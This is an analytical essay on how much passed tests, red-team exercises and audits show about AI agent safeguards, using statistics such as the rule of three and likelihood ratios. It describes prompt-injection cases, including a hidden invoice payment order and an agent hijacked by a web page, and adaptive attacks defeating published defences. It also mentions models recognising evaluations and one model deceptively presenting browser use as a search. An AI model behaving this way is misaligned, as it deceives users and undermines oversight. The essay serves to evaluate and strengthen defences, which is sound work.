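# How much a passing demonstration or external audit says about an AI safeguard

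## Safeguards, demonstrations and audits

Companies that build or sell AI systems usually support a safety claim by showing that a safeguard passed a test or by having an outside firm examine it. Vendors of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions, often do both. They then claim, roughly, that their guardrail blocked every attack in testing and that an independent firm has certified it. Buyers, insurers and regulators have to decide how much to believe, normally without seeing the tests or the auditor's working papers.

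Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its agent for writing software. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded against three of its models. Simon Willison, a software developer who quoted the announcement on his weblog, called these "big claims" and wrote that he wanted to believe them. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 1 September a researcher had tricked Claude Code into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic described this behaviour as working as designed. UiPath (2026), which sells software for automating office work, announced in March that its agents had earned a certificate called AIUC-1. Evaluators had tested the agents in more than 2,000 risk scenarios, and an outside auditor, Schellman,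 had conducted the certification. UiPath says the certificate confirms that its agents "operate safely and securely in real-world business environments", but those environments include far more situations than the tests could cover.

Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The public will therefore soon hear of many more audits, but no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko pointed out in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

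### AI agents and the safeguards around them

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the agent splits the goal into subtasks, decides how to do each one, uses a tool, looks at the result and adjusts. It may repeat this cycle hundreds of times before a person sees any output. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that goes wrong may have deleted files before anyone notices.

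Willison distinguishes such accidents from prompt injection, which he considers the greater worry. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read as it works. This works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing a specified harm. The harm must be specified because nobody can test a measure against harm in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable systems, defines the word similarly. A guardrail is a safeguard that checks or limits what an agent reads, says or does while the agent is running.

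Suppose an AI agent processes a company's incoming invoices and can send payments. Someone sends it an invoice with a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the full balance should be paid to a new account. The company and its software vendors can try to stop the payment at several points.

The earliest safeguard is trained into the model itself. Its developer can train it to refuse by grading very large numbers of responses and adjusting the model towards those with good grades, until it usually ignores a payment order in an invoice. This training produces a tendency, so the same order in other words or another language may get a different response. Because training happens before the agent runs, trained refusal is a safeguard but not a guardrail in the sense above.

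A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads text on its way into or out of the main model and classifies it, for instance as harmless or as an injection. The filter gives each text a score, and the operator chooses the score at which text is blocked. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless text, such as genuine invoices. Reports of the share of attacks a filter blocked should therefore include the share of ordinary work it blocked.

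Permission rules don't need a language model. The bank connection accepts payments only to listed suppliers, and only up to a set sum, whatever the agent requests. No wording in the invoice can get round this, because the rule does not use the invoice's text. For the same reason, the rule cannot distinguish a fraudulent payment to a listed supplier from a proper one. The Agent Security Index, an online directory of 102 security tools for agents, has categories for products of this type: gateways that control which tools an agent can reach, and systems that give each agent its own narrow credentials. Other products examine the specific action an agent is about to take. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting*, describes one from the security company Bitdefender, a free Mac program that blocks malicious actions before the agent carries them out.

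Monitoring means recording each step the agent takes and raising an alarm when something looks wrong, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account at three in the morning. The money may be gone by then, so unless the monitor can stop the agent mid-task, monitoring is better at preventing further losses than the first one.

The remaining safeguard is human approval, where the agent asks a person before it does anything risky. The evidence for it is poor. Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers and planted dangerous commands among the ones they had to approve. The testers caught 13.6% of them, while Anthropic's automatic classifier caught 89%, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026). People who have just approved a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic had a product decision that depended on the result, and a paid tester has less to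 lose than someone whose own files are at stake, but the gap is very wide. In August 2026 the company switched most of its paying users from approval requests to auto mode, which uses the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the change as a way to let agents work alone for longer and to catch more dangerous commands.

Auto mode is also the setting in which none of the 720 attacks succeeded. The system could get a perfect test score even though its classifier misses about one planted command in nine, because the attacks also had to get past the model's own training and because the two tests used different material. A claim that "the guardrail" blocked everything may therefore come from a test of the whole system rather than the guardrail alone.

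### Tests, audits and certificates

A demonstration is a test or public trial, usually arranged by the developer, in which onlookers or readers see the safeguard work. An external audit is an examination by an outside party, against stated criteria, that ends in a report or certificate. Each term covers several practices, and vendors are not careful about which one they mean.

| Form | Who runs it | What they examine | What document results |
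|---|---|---|---|
| Live demonstration | The developer or vendor | A handful of attacks that the presenter chose | A recording or slides, often nothing |
| Benchmark score | Anyone who has the test set | Responses to a fixed collection of cases | A percentage, sometimes with a paper on the method |
| Red-team exercise | Specialists, on the staff or hired | The system under deliberate attack, within an agreed scope and time | A list of attacks that worked, with advice on repairs; often private |
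| Open challenge | The developer or a contest host | The system under attack from anyone who enters and keeps to the rules | A prize list or a count of successful attacks |
| Audit | A qualified outside party | Systems, records and practices, against stated criteria | An audit report |
| Attestation | An independent professional, often from an accounting firm | A statement made by the company's managers | A signed opinion on that statement |
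| Certificate | A certification body | Whether the audit evidence satisfies a published standard | A certificate for a named product or organisation, usually with an expiry date |

Benchmark scores are the easiest of these to compare and to overinterpret. For *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the company Mozilla.ai tested several freely available guardrails on existing datasets. One filter, PIGuard, did well at detecting prompt injections in the email and table portions of the BIPIA dataset. The guardrails tested on faulty tool calls, where the agent uses the wrong tool or uses a tool wrongly, had difficulty detecting them. The PIGuard result is useful to someone whose agent reads emails and tables, but it doesn't show that PIGuard stops prompt injection in general.

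An outside laboratory can also run a test of this kind at a vendor's request. F5, which sells network security products, reports that its AI guardrail blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs (98.36%) and let 323 through in an evaluation with the laboratory SecureIQLab. The Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code was similar in form, with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand. Outsiders ran both tests, which removes some obvious ways of cheating but doesn't make either test an audit.

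In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and try to make the system fail. Milliman, a consulting firm, had the security company DeepKeep attack an agent whose only guardrail was a filter that sorted requests by topic. DeepKeep bypassed the filter in nearly every category of a standard list of agent risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Milliman concluded that an agent needs guardrails at several points between request and action. It also published the failure, which a vendor of the filter would have had less reason to do. Red-team reports on commercial products usually stay with the client, and the public sees only a sentence about the outcome.

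An open challenge invites outsiders to do the same job for a prize, within a limited time. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each flaw they report, so someone who happens to find a flaw a year after launch can still be paid.

Criteria set an audit apart from all of these. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. They distinguish evaluation, which measures or describes some property of a system, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. A laboratory that reports a block rate of 98% has evaluated a filter, but an auditor has to state what the filter was supposed to achieve and whether it did. The auditor may also need to see much more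 than the system's outputs. Most outside evaluators of AI models today have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot inspect anything inside it.

Attestation is a term from accounting. A company's managers make a written statement, for example that only authorised staff could access customer data throughout the year. An accountant gathers evidence on the statement and signs an opinion. The opinion covers only that statement, so a company that asserts little can get a clean report.

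A certificate is the shortest of these documents and usually the only one a customer sees. It does not show the steps that led to it. In the scheme Schellman describes, an applicant has its policies and technical safeguards reviewed for gaps, closes those gaps, and then undergoes technical tests and finally the audit. The whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because a certificate for "the agent" may not cover the one on sale.

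In practice, people use these terms loosely. The UiPath announcement uses "certification", "verification", "validation" and "audit" for the same engagement, and the auditor's chief executive adds "attest". Readers are likely to assume the strongest meaning. Accountants have long complained of an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor agreed to do. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to AI.

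### Smart contracts as a comparison

Audits of AI agents are too new to have much of a track record, but audits of cryptocurrency software have a longer one. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. A DeFi (decentralised finance) protocol is a financial service built from smart contracts. A lending protocol, for instance, might accept a deposit worth $150 in one currency and let the depositor borrow $100 in another. If the deposit loses too much value, the program sells it to cover the loan. No loan officer reviews the requests, so the program pays anyone whose request satisfies its rules, even if its programmers never imagined such a request.

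An exploit is an attack that uses a flaw in a program to get a result its designers did not intend, in this field usually a transfer of other people's money. In one classic version, the contract sends out a withdrawal before it reduces the customer's balance. The attacker has the money sent to a second program, which requests the same withdrawal again as soon as the money arrives. Because the balance has not yet been reduced, the contract pays again, and the cycle repeats. In 2016 an attacker used this method to take about 3.6 million units of the currency ether from an investment fund called The DAO. To catch such mistakes before launch, developers pay specialist firms for code audits. The auditors read the source code, often for a few weeks, run tools that test it with unusual inputs, and write a report that ranks each flaw by severity and notes which ones the developers repaired.

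Many protocols publish these reports because depositors want to see them, and keep a bug bounty open afterwards. The comparison with AI safeguards is useful mainly because attackers have a strong financial motive to persist. A person who breaks a protocol can steal millions of dollars, and a person who tries and fails gets nothing. Losses also show up on a public ledger, often within minutes, whereas a company whose agent has leaked customer data may keep quiet about it for months. Researchers can therefore compare a large number of audits with what later happened to the same systems. Code auditors probably have the easier job, though. A smart contract does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, and an auditor who finds a flaw can point to the line of code. A language model may refuse a hidden instruction nine times and obey it on the tenth, and the auditor has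 no line of code to point to.

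## What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose the company with the invoice agent is about to buy a filter, and the vendor reports that it blocked all 300 fraudulent invoices in a test. The company could take that result as evidence for any of three claims. The weakest is that the filter can recognise a fraudulent invoice. A stronger claim is that it lets through at most a certain share of fraudulent invoices, such as one in a hundred. The strongest is that no attacker can write an invoice that gets past it.

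One blocked invoice shows that the filter can work, provided nobody rigged the demonstration. A long run of blocked invoices can put an upper limit on the failure rate, under conditions that need checking. No run can establish the strongest claim, because it covers every invoice anyone could write and the testers have tried only 300. A single attack that gets through refutes it. F5's guardrail let some hostile inputs through, so the strongest claim is false for that product, but the test was large enough to measure the failure rate on the inputs tested quite precisely, at about 1.6%.

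A failure rate applies only to the set of attempts it was measured on. An attacker who finds one wording that works will send it again, and what matters then is how often that wording succeeds. This is how Claude Code could withstand every attempt in one test and still fail repeatedly against a researcher elsewhere.

For some safeguards, a proof can cover every case, which testing cannot do. A permission rule that refuses payments above $10,000 may be short enough for an engineer to prove, from its code, that it refuses all of them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, see a use for such proofs but point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ. A proof about the payment rule would not cover a second bank connection that the engineer didn't know about.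 An engineer could not write such a proof for a fraudulent-invoice filter built on a language model, because nobody has a formal description of a fraudulent invoice.

### The ceiling on the failure rate

Let p be the chance that the safeguard fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. A safeguard that fails often is unlikely to produce a clean run, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

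(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal statement to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The filter that blocked all 300 invoices may therefore still let through one in a hundred. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Code give a ceiling of about one in 240, if every attempt counts as a separate trial. To lower the ceiling to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million passes in a row.

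The "95% confidence" attached to these ceilings means that if the true failure rate were above the ceiling, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the ceiling, but that claim would also require a view of how likely various failure rates were before the test.

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's laboratory, does the reverse calculation and works out how often an unsafe model would pass every test by luck. The table gives some of Kaur's figures.

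| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The columns for 520 and 2,100 trials match the sizes of real test sets. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. A model that fails one time in a thousand would get a perfect score on AdvBench more than half the time.

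Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, and the table shows that 520 clean trials are strong evidence against failures as common as one in a hundred. Kaur compares how well a clean run and a run with exactly one failure distinguish a given failure rate from half that rate. At one in a hundred, a clean run of 520 carries about 1.4 times as much information as a run with one failure. At one in ten thousand, the run with one failure carries about 26 times as much as the clean one, because a clean run is likely at either rate.

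Testers should choose the claim first and then work out how many trials are needed to support it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents operate through different kinds of network interface, does this. It calls for a few hundred runs of each configuration to support the claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs. Vendors more often announce the number of trials and leave readers to infer the claim.

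### What happens over many attempts

Even a low failure rate adds up. If the safeguard has to work on k independent occasions, the chance that it fails at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a safeguard fails against 0.1% of attacks, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 1,000 independent attacks and more than 99% after 5,000. Only attacks count toward these totals, so a company that processes 1,000 invoices a day but receives one fraudulent invoice a week would take about nineteen years to reach 1,000 attacks. An agent that reads the open web for millions of users could reach that number within hours.

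Together, the two formulas imply that 300 passes are consistent, at the usual level of confidence, with a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 300 attacks. After n passes, the ceiling on p is the rate at which a clean run of n has a 5% chance, so at that rate the next n attacks have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. That rate is the pessimistic end of what the data allow, but a buyer who reads "300 out of 300" is unlikely to think of it.

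*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests, without any of the tricks people use to get round that training. When each model gave its most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 with 1.0%. The researchers then let the answers vary at random, as chatbots' answers normally do, and collected 10,000 answers to each of the same requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Phi-4 to 27.1%. The models had some small chance of complying all along, but one answer per request was too few to show it.

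When an attack has several steps, the risk also depends on what the attacker loses by failing. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. Complete successes are rare, so testers often split the task into steps, place the agent at the start of each and let it try a few times. An agent might fail all ten tries at each step of a four-step task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before this record stops supporting the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps every step it has completed.

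How fast the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on whether failures erase earlier progress. If a task has k steps and each of B attempts has the same small chance p of completing the next step, the chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k when failures erase everything and (B × p)^k / k! when they erase nothing. With four steps, doubling the attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by sixteen in the second. The same reasoning should apply to attacks on a guardrail. An attacker who can plant a note that persists in an agent's long-term memory keeps some progress after each failure, so a test that resets the agent between attempts will underestimate that attacker.

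### The conditions behind the arithmetic

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and representative, that the system in use is the one that passed, and that the grader recognises every failure. When any of these assumptions is wrong, the safeguard tends to look better than it is.

Independence usually fails because testers reuse scenarios. Ten runs of one fraudulent invoice say less than one run each of ten different invoices, since a filter that recognises an invoice once will probably recognise it again. Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size,

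n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ (rho) measures how alike the outcomes within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Kaur points out how quickly the correction bites: with 25 runs per scenario and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one.

The Claude Code test averaged ten attempts at each of its 72 scenarios. If ρ is 0.1, the 720 attempts are worth about 379 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.42% to about 0.8%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 131, and the ceiling is 2.3%. If every attempt within a scenario would always end the same way, the effective sample is 72 and the ceiling is about 4%. These figures are approximate because the formula corrects a variance and doesn't count actual trials. Estimating ρ requires seeing whether failures cluster in certain scenarios, which is impossible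 when there are no failures, so a careful reader has to consider every ceiling from 0.4% to 4%.

Publications often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's older Claude 2 (a model card is a document describing a model and its tests). It reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses. The published figure is therefore a rate per prompt, while users would want to know the rate per response. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts, which is the sort of bunching that ρ measures.

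If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would need another expert, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. A red-team report of "over 2,000 prompts" may therefore describe only a dozen independent attempts to break the system.

The trials must also resemble what the safeguard will face in use, including adaptive attackers, who study a safeguard and change their approach until something works. Running more trials doesn't make up for unrepresentative ones. If fraudsters send invoices as images and the test used only text, even three million passes set no upper bound on the failure rate for images.

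The requirement that the system stay the same is harder to meet than it looks, partly because developers repair flaws during testing. When a test exposes a flaw, the developer fixes it and repeats the test, and the final report shows a clean run. But the fix changes the program, so any earlier passes belong to a different program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure.

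A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 judged whether a piece of work came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled real traffic as evaluation 5.4% of the time and traditional test sets almost 100% of the time. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better in it, but treating a run of passed tests as a sample of normal behaviour assumes that recognition makes no difference.

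The grader, which is often another language model, can also miss failures. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a framework for testing agents on realistic tasks, grades each run twice. A language model reads the record of the agent's actions, and fixed rules check the agent's working environment for concrete damage. The framework reports how often the language model called a run safe when the rules had found damage. Each missed failure counts as a pass, so if the grader catches a share g of failures, the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × g). With a grader that catches 60% of failures, 300 apparent passes give a ceiling of about 1.7%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader.

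### Limits on testing for very high reliability

The same arithmetic applies to flight-control software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. A laboratory testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

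Engineers had hoped to get around this by using a statistical model to project how the failure rate falls as they find and fix bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli studied, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first bug was removed and under 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed. But the last bugs cause failures so rarely that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear, even if the trend continued that far, and nobody had any evidence that it would.

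Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it survives a further x hours is t / (t + x). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The pessimistic calculation above allowed a 95% chance of failure over the same period because it used the worst failure rate that the data could not rule out, while Littlewood and Strigini averaged over all the possible rates. In both calculations, the length of the test sets the scale of the failure-free period it can support. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, an observer who starts with no opinion must first watch the program run that long without one.

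A strong prior belief in a system's reliability would reduce the testing needed, but someone has to justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual justifications, including a developer's record, and found them weaker than people suppose. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten out of ten, that is about 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft. Combining a good record with a long test without failures gives somewhat more confidence than either alone, but they did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

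According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can rarely demonstrate the reliability that level requires.

This may apply less to AI guardrails, because their vendors do not usually promise one failure in a billion. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that fits AI better than aircraft. If a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can run them quickly, testing takes much less time. If software handles one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the tests take 16 days. A tester can also save time by running thousands of copies of an agent at once. Three million runs of ten minutes each would take one machine 57 years, but a thousand machines could finish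 in three weeks, which is within the means of a large developer.

The main obstacles are therefore the attacks and the grading, rather than computing time. A tester can't easily get three million attacks that differ from one another and resemble what real attackers would do, or a grader that makes almost no mistakes on them. Butler and Finelli noticed the grading problem in their own field, where deciding whether a program's answer was right often took longer than producing it.

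Littlewood and Strigini's most useful advice is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear power guidelines that never let a plant's designers assume safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the designers had to provide separate protection. For the invoice agent, a cap on payments to new accounts provides that protection. With the cap, a filter that fails 1% of the time may be good enough, and 300 independent and representative trials can support that figure.

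### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail result discards information. A model gets the same pass whether it had a one-in-ten chance of complying with a request or would never have complied. Several research groups have tried to recover that information, so that they can use a small test to learn about failures that did not occur in it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, who work at or with Anthropic, start from each request's own probability of producing the bad behaviour (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Most requests have a tiny probability, and most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few with the largest. The researchers plot the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, on a suitable scale, against how rare such requests are. The points tend to lie near a straight line, which the researchers extend to predict the highest probability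 in a much larger set. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for deliberate misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten either way is a wide margin of error, but such a forecast is still far better than none. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source. They acknowledge that their attackers do not adapt and that real ones may. The forecast estimates what would happen with a hundred times more of the same requests, which is reasonable for ordinary users but a poor guide to what a determined thief would do.

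Angell and colleagues use another method to estimate the probability of rare failures. They adjust a model's internals so that it misbehaves more readily, collect answers from this altered version, and weight each answer by how probable it would have been from the original. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from just 500 answers. Their method requires access to the model's internals, so evaluators with only black-box access cannot use it.

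In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing resources. Their method needs only the model's outputs, and it produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. It generates prompts from a fixed random process, keeps those that bring out the worst behaviour, and varies them step by step towards something worse, while tracking how improbable each step was. The estimate holds only for prompts from that random process, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating it as a rate for real use. It is better suited to comparing models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which also concentrates its trials where failures are likely, found that models with over 99.9% accuracy, which would look the same on an ordinary leaderboard, differed by up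 to 2.4 times in how often they failed.

The most direct check against reality comes from OpenAI. Before it releases a model, the company can take recent conversations with the previous model, delete the last answer and have the new model write its own. The share of bad answers serves as a forecast, which the company compares with the rate it counts after release. Across several releases and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned a form of deception in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues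 attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which they hope to reduce.

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and recommends adversarial testing for rarer events. Replaying ordinary conversations is a way to learn about ordinary use. For the buyer of a guardrail, this line of work can lower the upper bound on the failure rate faster than 3/n would allow, but only by assuming that unseen failures follow the pattern of those already seen, which a new kind of attack by definition does not.

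### From a pass to a degree of belief

A buyer in the end has to decide how likely it is that the safeguard is sound. Failure rates do not answer that alone, and the buyer may be looking at an audit report that contains no trial count. The likelihood ratio is a more general tool. It is the number of times likelier a pass is if the safeguard is sound than if it has a serious flaw, and it converts an opinion held before the test into one held after it:

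odds after the pass = odds before × likelihood ratio.

To find the ratio for an examination of any kind, consider how a safeguard with a serious flaw could pass. The flaw may lie outside what the examiner looked at. Call the chance that it lies inside the coverage, c. The examiner may look in the right place and miss it. Call the chance of finding a flaw that lies inside the coverage the sensitivity, s. Or the examiner may find the flaw and issue a pass without anyone having fixed it. Call the chance of that the withheld-finding rate, f. The flaw prevents the pass only if it lies inside the coverage, the examiner finds it, and the examiner acts on it, which has a probability of c × s × (1 − f). In every other case the flawed safeguard passes. If a sound safeguard always passes, then

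likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − c s (1 − f)).

If an examination covers everything (c = 1), the examiner never withholds a finding (f = 0), and the examination catches 60% of serious flaws, the ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5. After a pass, a buyer who thought the safeguard as likely to be sound as not should put the chance that it is sound at 2.5/3.5, or 71%. If the examination catches 90% instead, the ratio is 10 and the chance rises to 91%. The table adds less ideal examinations and a more sceptical buyer.

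| Coverage (c) | Sensitivity (s) | Withheld-finding rate (f) | Likelihood ratio | Chance sound, from 50% | Chance sound, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 65% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 78% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 61% | 28% |

The inputs multiply, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. An examiner with perfect sensitivity and perfect honesty who covers half of the places where a flaw could lie gets a ratio of only 2. The starting odds matter as much as the examination does. The same 90% examination leaves one buyer 91% confident and the other 71% confident because they started with different odds. The figures in the table are illustrative. The exploit record of audited smart contracts helps estimate the starting odds. Evidence on s comes next, from tests with more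 and less realistic attackers, and later sections cover c and f.

For a plain run of tests, s comes from the zero-failure arithmetic. If a serious flaw makes the safeguard fail on a share p of trials, n independent trials will expose it with probability s = 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the 300 fraudulent invoices and a flaw that lets through 1% of them, s is 95% and the ratio is about 20. For a flaw that lets through 0.1%, s is 26% and the ratio is about 1.35, which raises even odds that the safeguard is sound to only 57%. The 300 passes are therefore strong evidence against the first flaw but almost no evidence against the second, and a buyer has to decide what failure rate would be serious.

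The formula simplifies in several ways. It treats a safeguard as either sound or seriously flawed, though real safeguards vary by degree. It treats a repaired safeguard as a new version that must pass its own examination. It also assumes that sound safeguards always pass, but a harsh enough examination would fail some of them. If a sound safeguard passes only with probability a, the ratio shrinks to a / (1 − c s (1 − f)). Kaur illustrates why this matters with two imaginary attack campaigns, each of which breaks 90% of unsafe models. The first also breaks 10% of acceptable models, so an acceptable model is nine times as likely to survive it as an unsafe one. The second breaks 85% of acceptable models, so an acceptable model is only one and a half times as likely to survive. When a testing firm advertises how often it breaks its clients' systems, a buyer also needs to know how often it breaks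 acceptable ones.

The firm could measure its sensitivity by running its procedure on a system with a known flaw and counting how often it finds the flaw. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable systems but almost never publish the result of such a test. Without this measurement, s is a guess, and vendors will tend to guess high.

A buyer who asks for a second test learns more from it if it is independent of the first. If two examiners each catch 60% of flaws and work independently, each pass multiplies the odds that the safeguard is sound by 2.5. Two passes multiply them by 6.25, which raises a 50% chance to 86%. But if the second examiner runs the same attacks as the first, the second will very probably miss any flaw the first missed, so the second pass adds little evidence.

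## Whether the tests resembled real attackers and real use

A buyer can seldom measure a test's sensitivity, but can roughly judge it by how the testers chose their attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the safeguard being tested, often ones published because they worked on an earlier model. A developer can do well on such a test by blocking whatever those attacks have in common, such as a stock phrase. Real attackers drop the phrase once it stops working, so a test with adaptive attackers is much more likely to expose a serious flaw.

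### What adaptive attackers found

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original publications had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

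For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat it. In each of their automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to improve the next batch. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

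Three of the defences use prompting, which adds instructions or markers to the text the model reads. Two are meant to stop prompt injection. As few as 1% of attacks got past them in a static test, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The third is meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat it up to 98% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the static test to 96% with adaptive attacks. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Another defence, MELON, relies on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. The automated search still beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

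These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they do show that the earlier passes were weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a run of successes also applies to a run of failures. After 12 failures out of 12, an observer with no other information should put the chance that a thirteenth defence holds up at 1 in 14, or about 7%. That figure is rough because the researchers chose the 12 to cover a range of techniques rather than at random.

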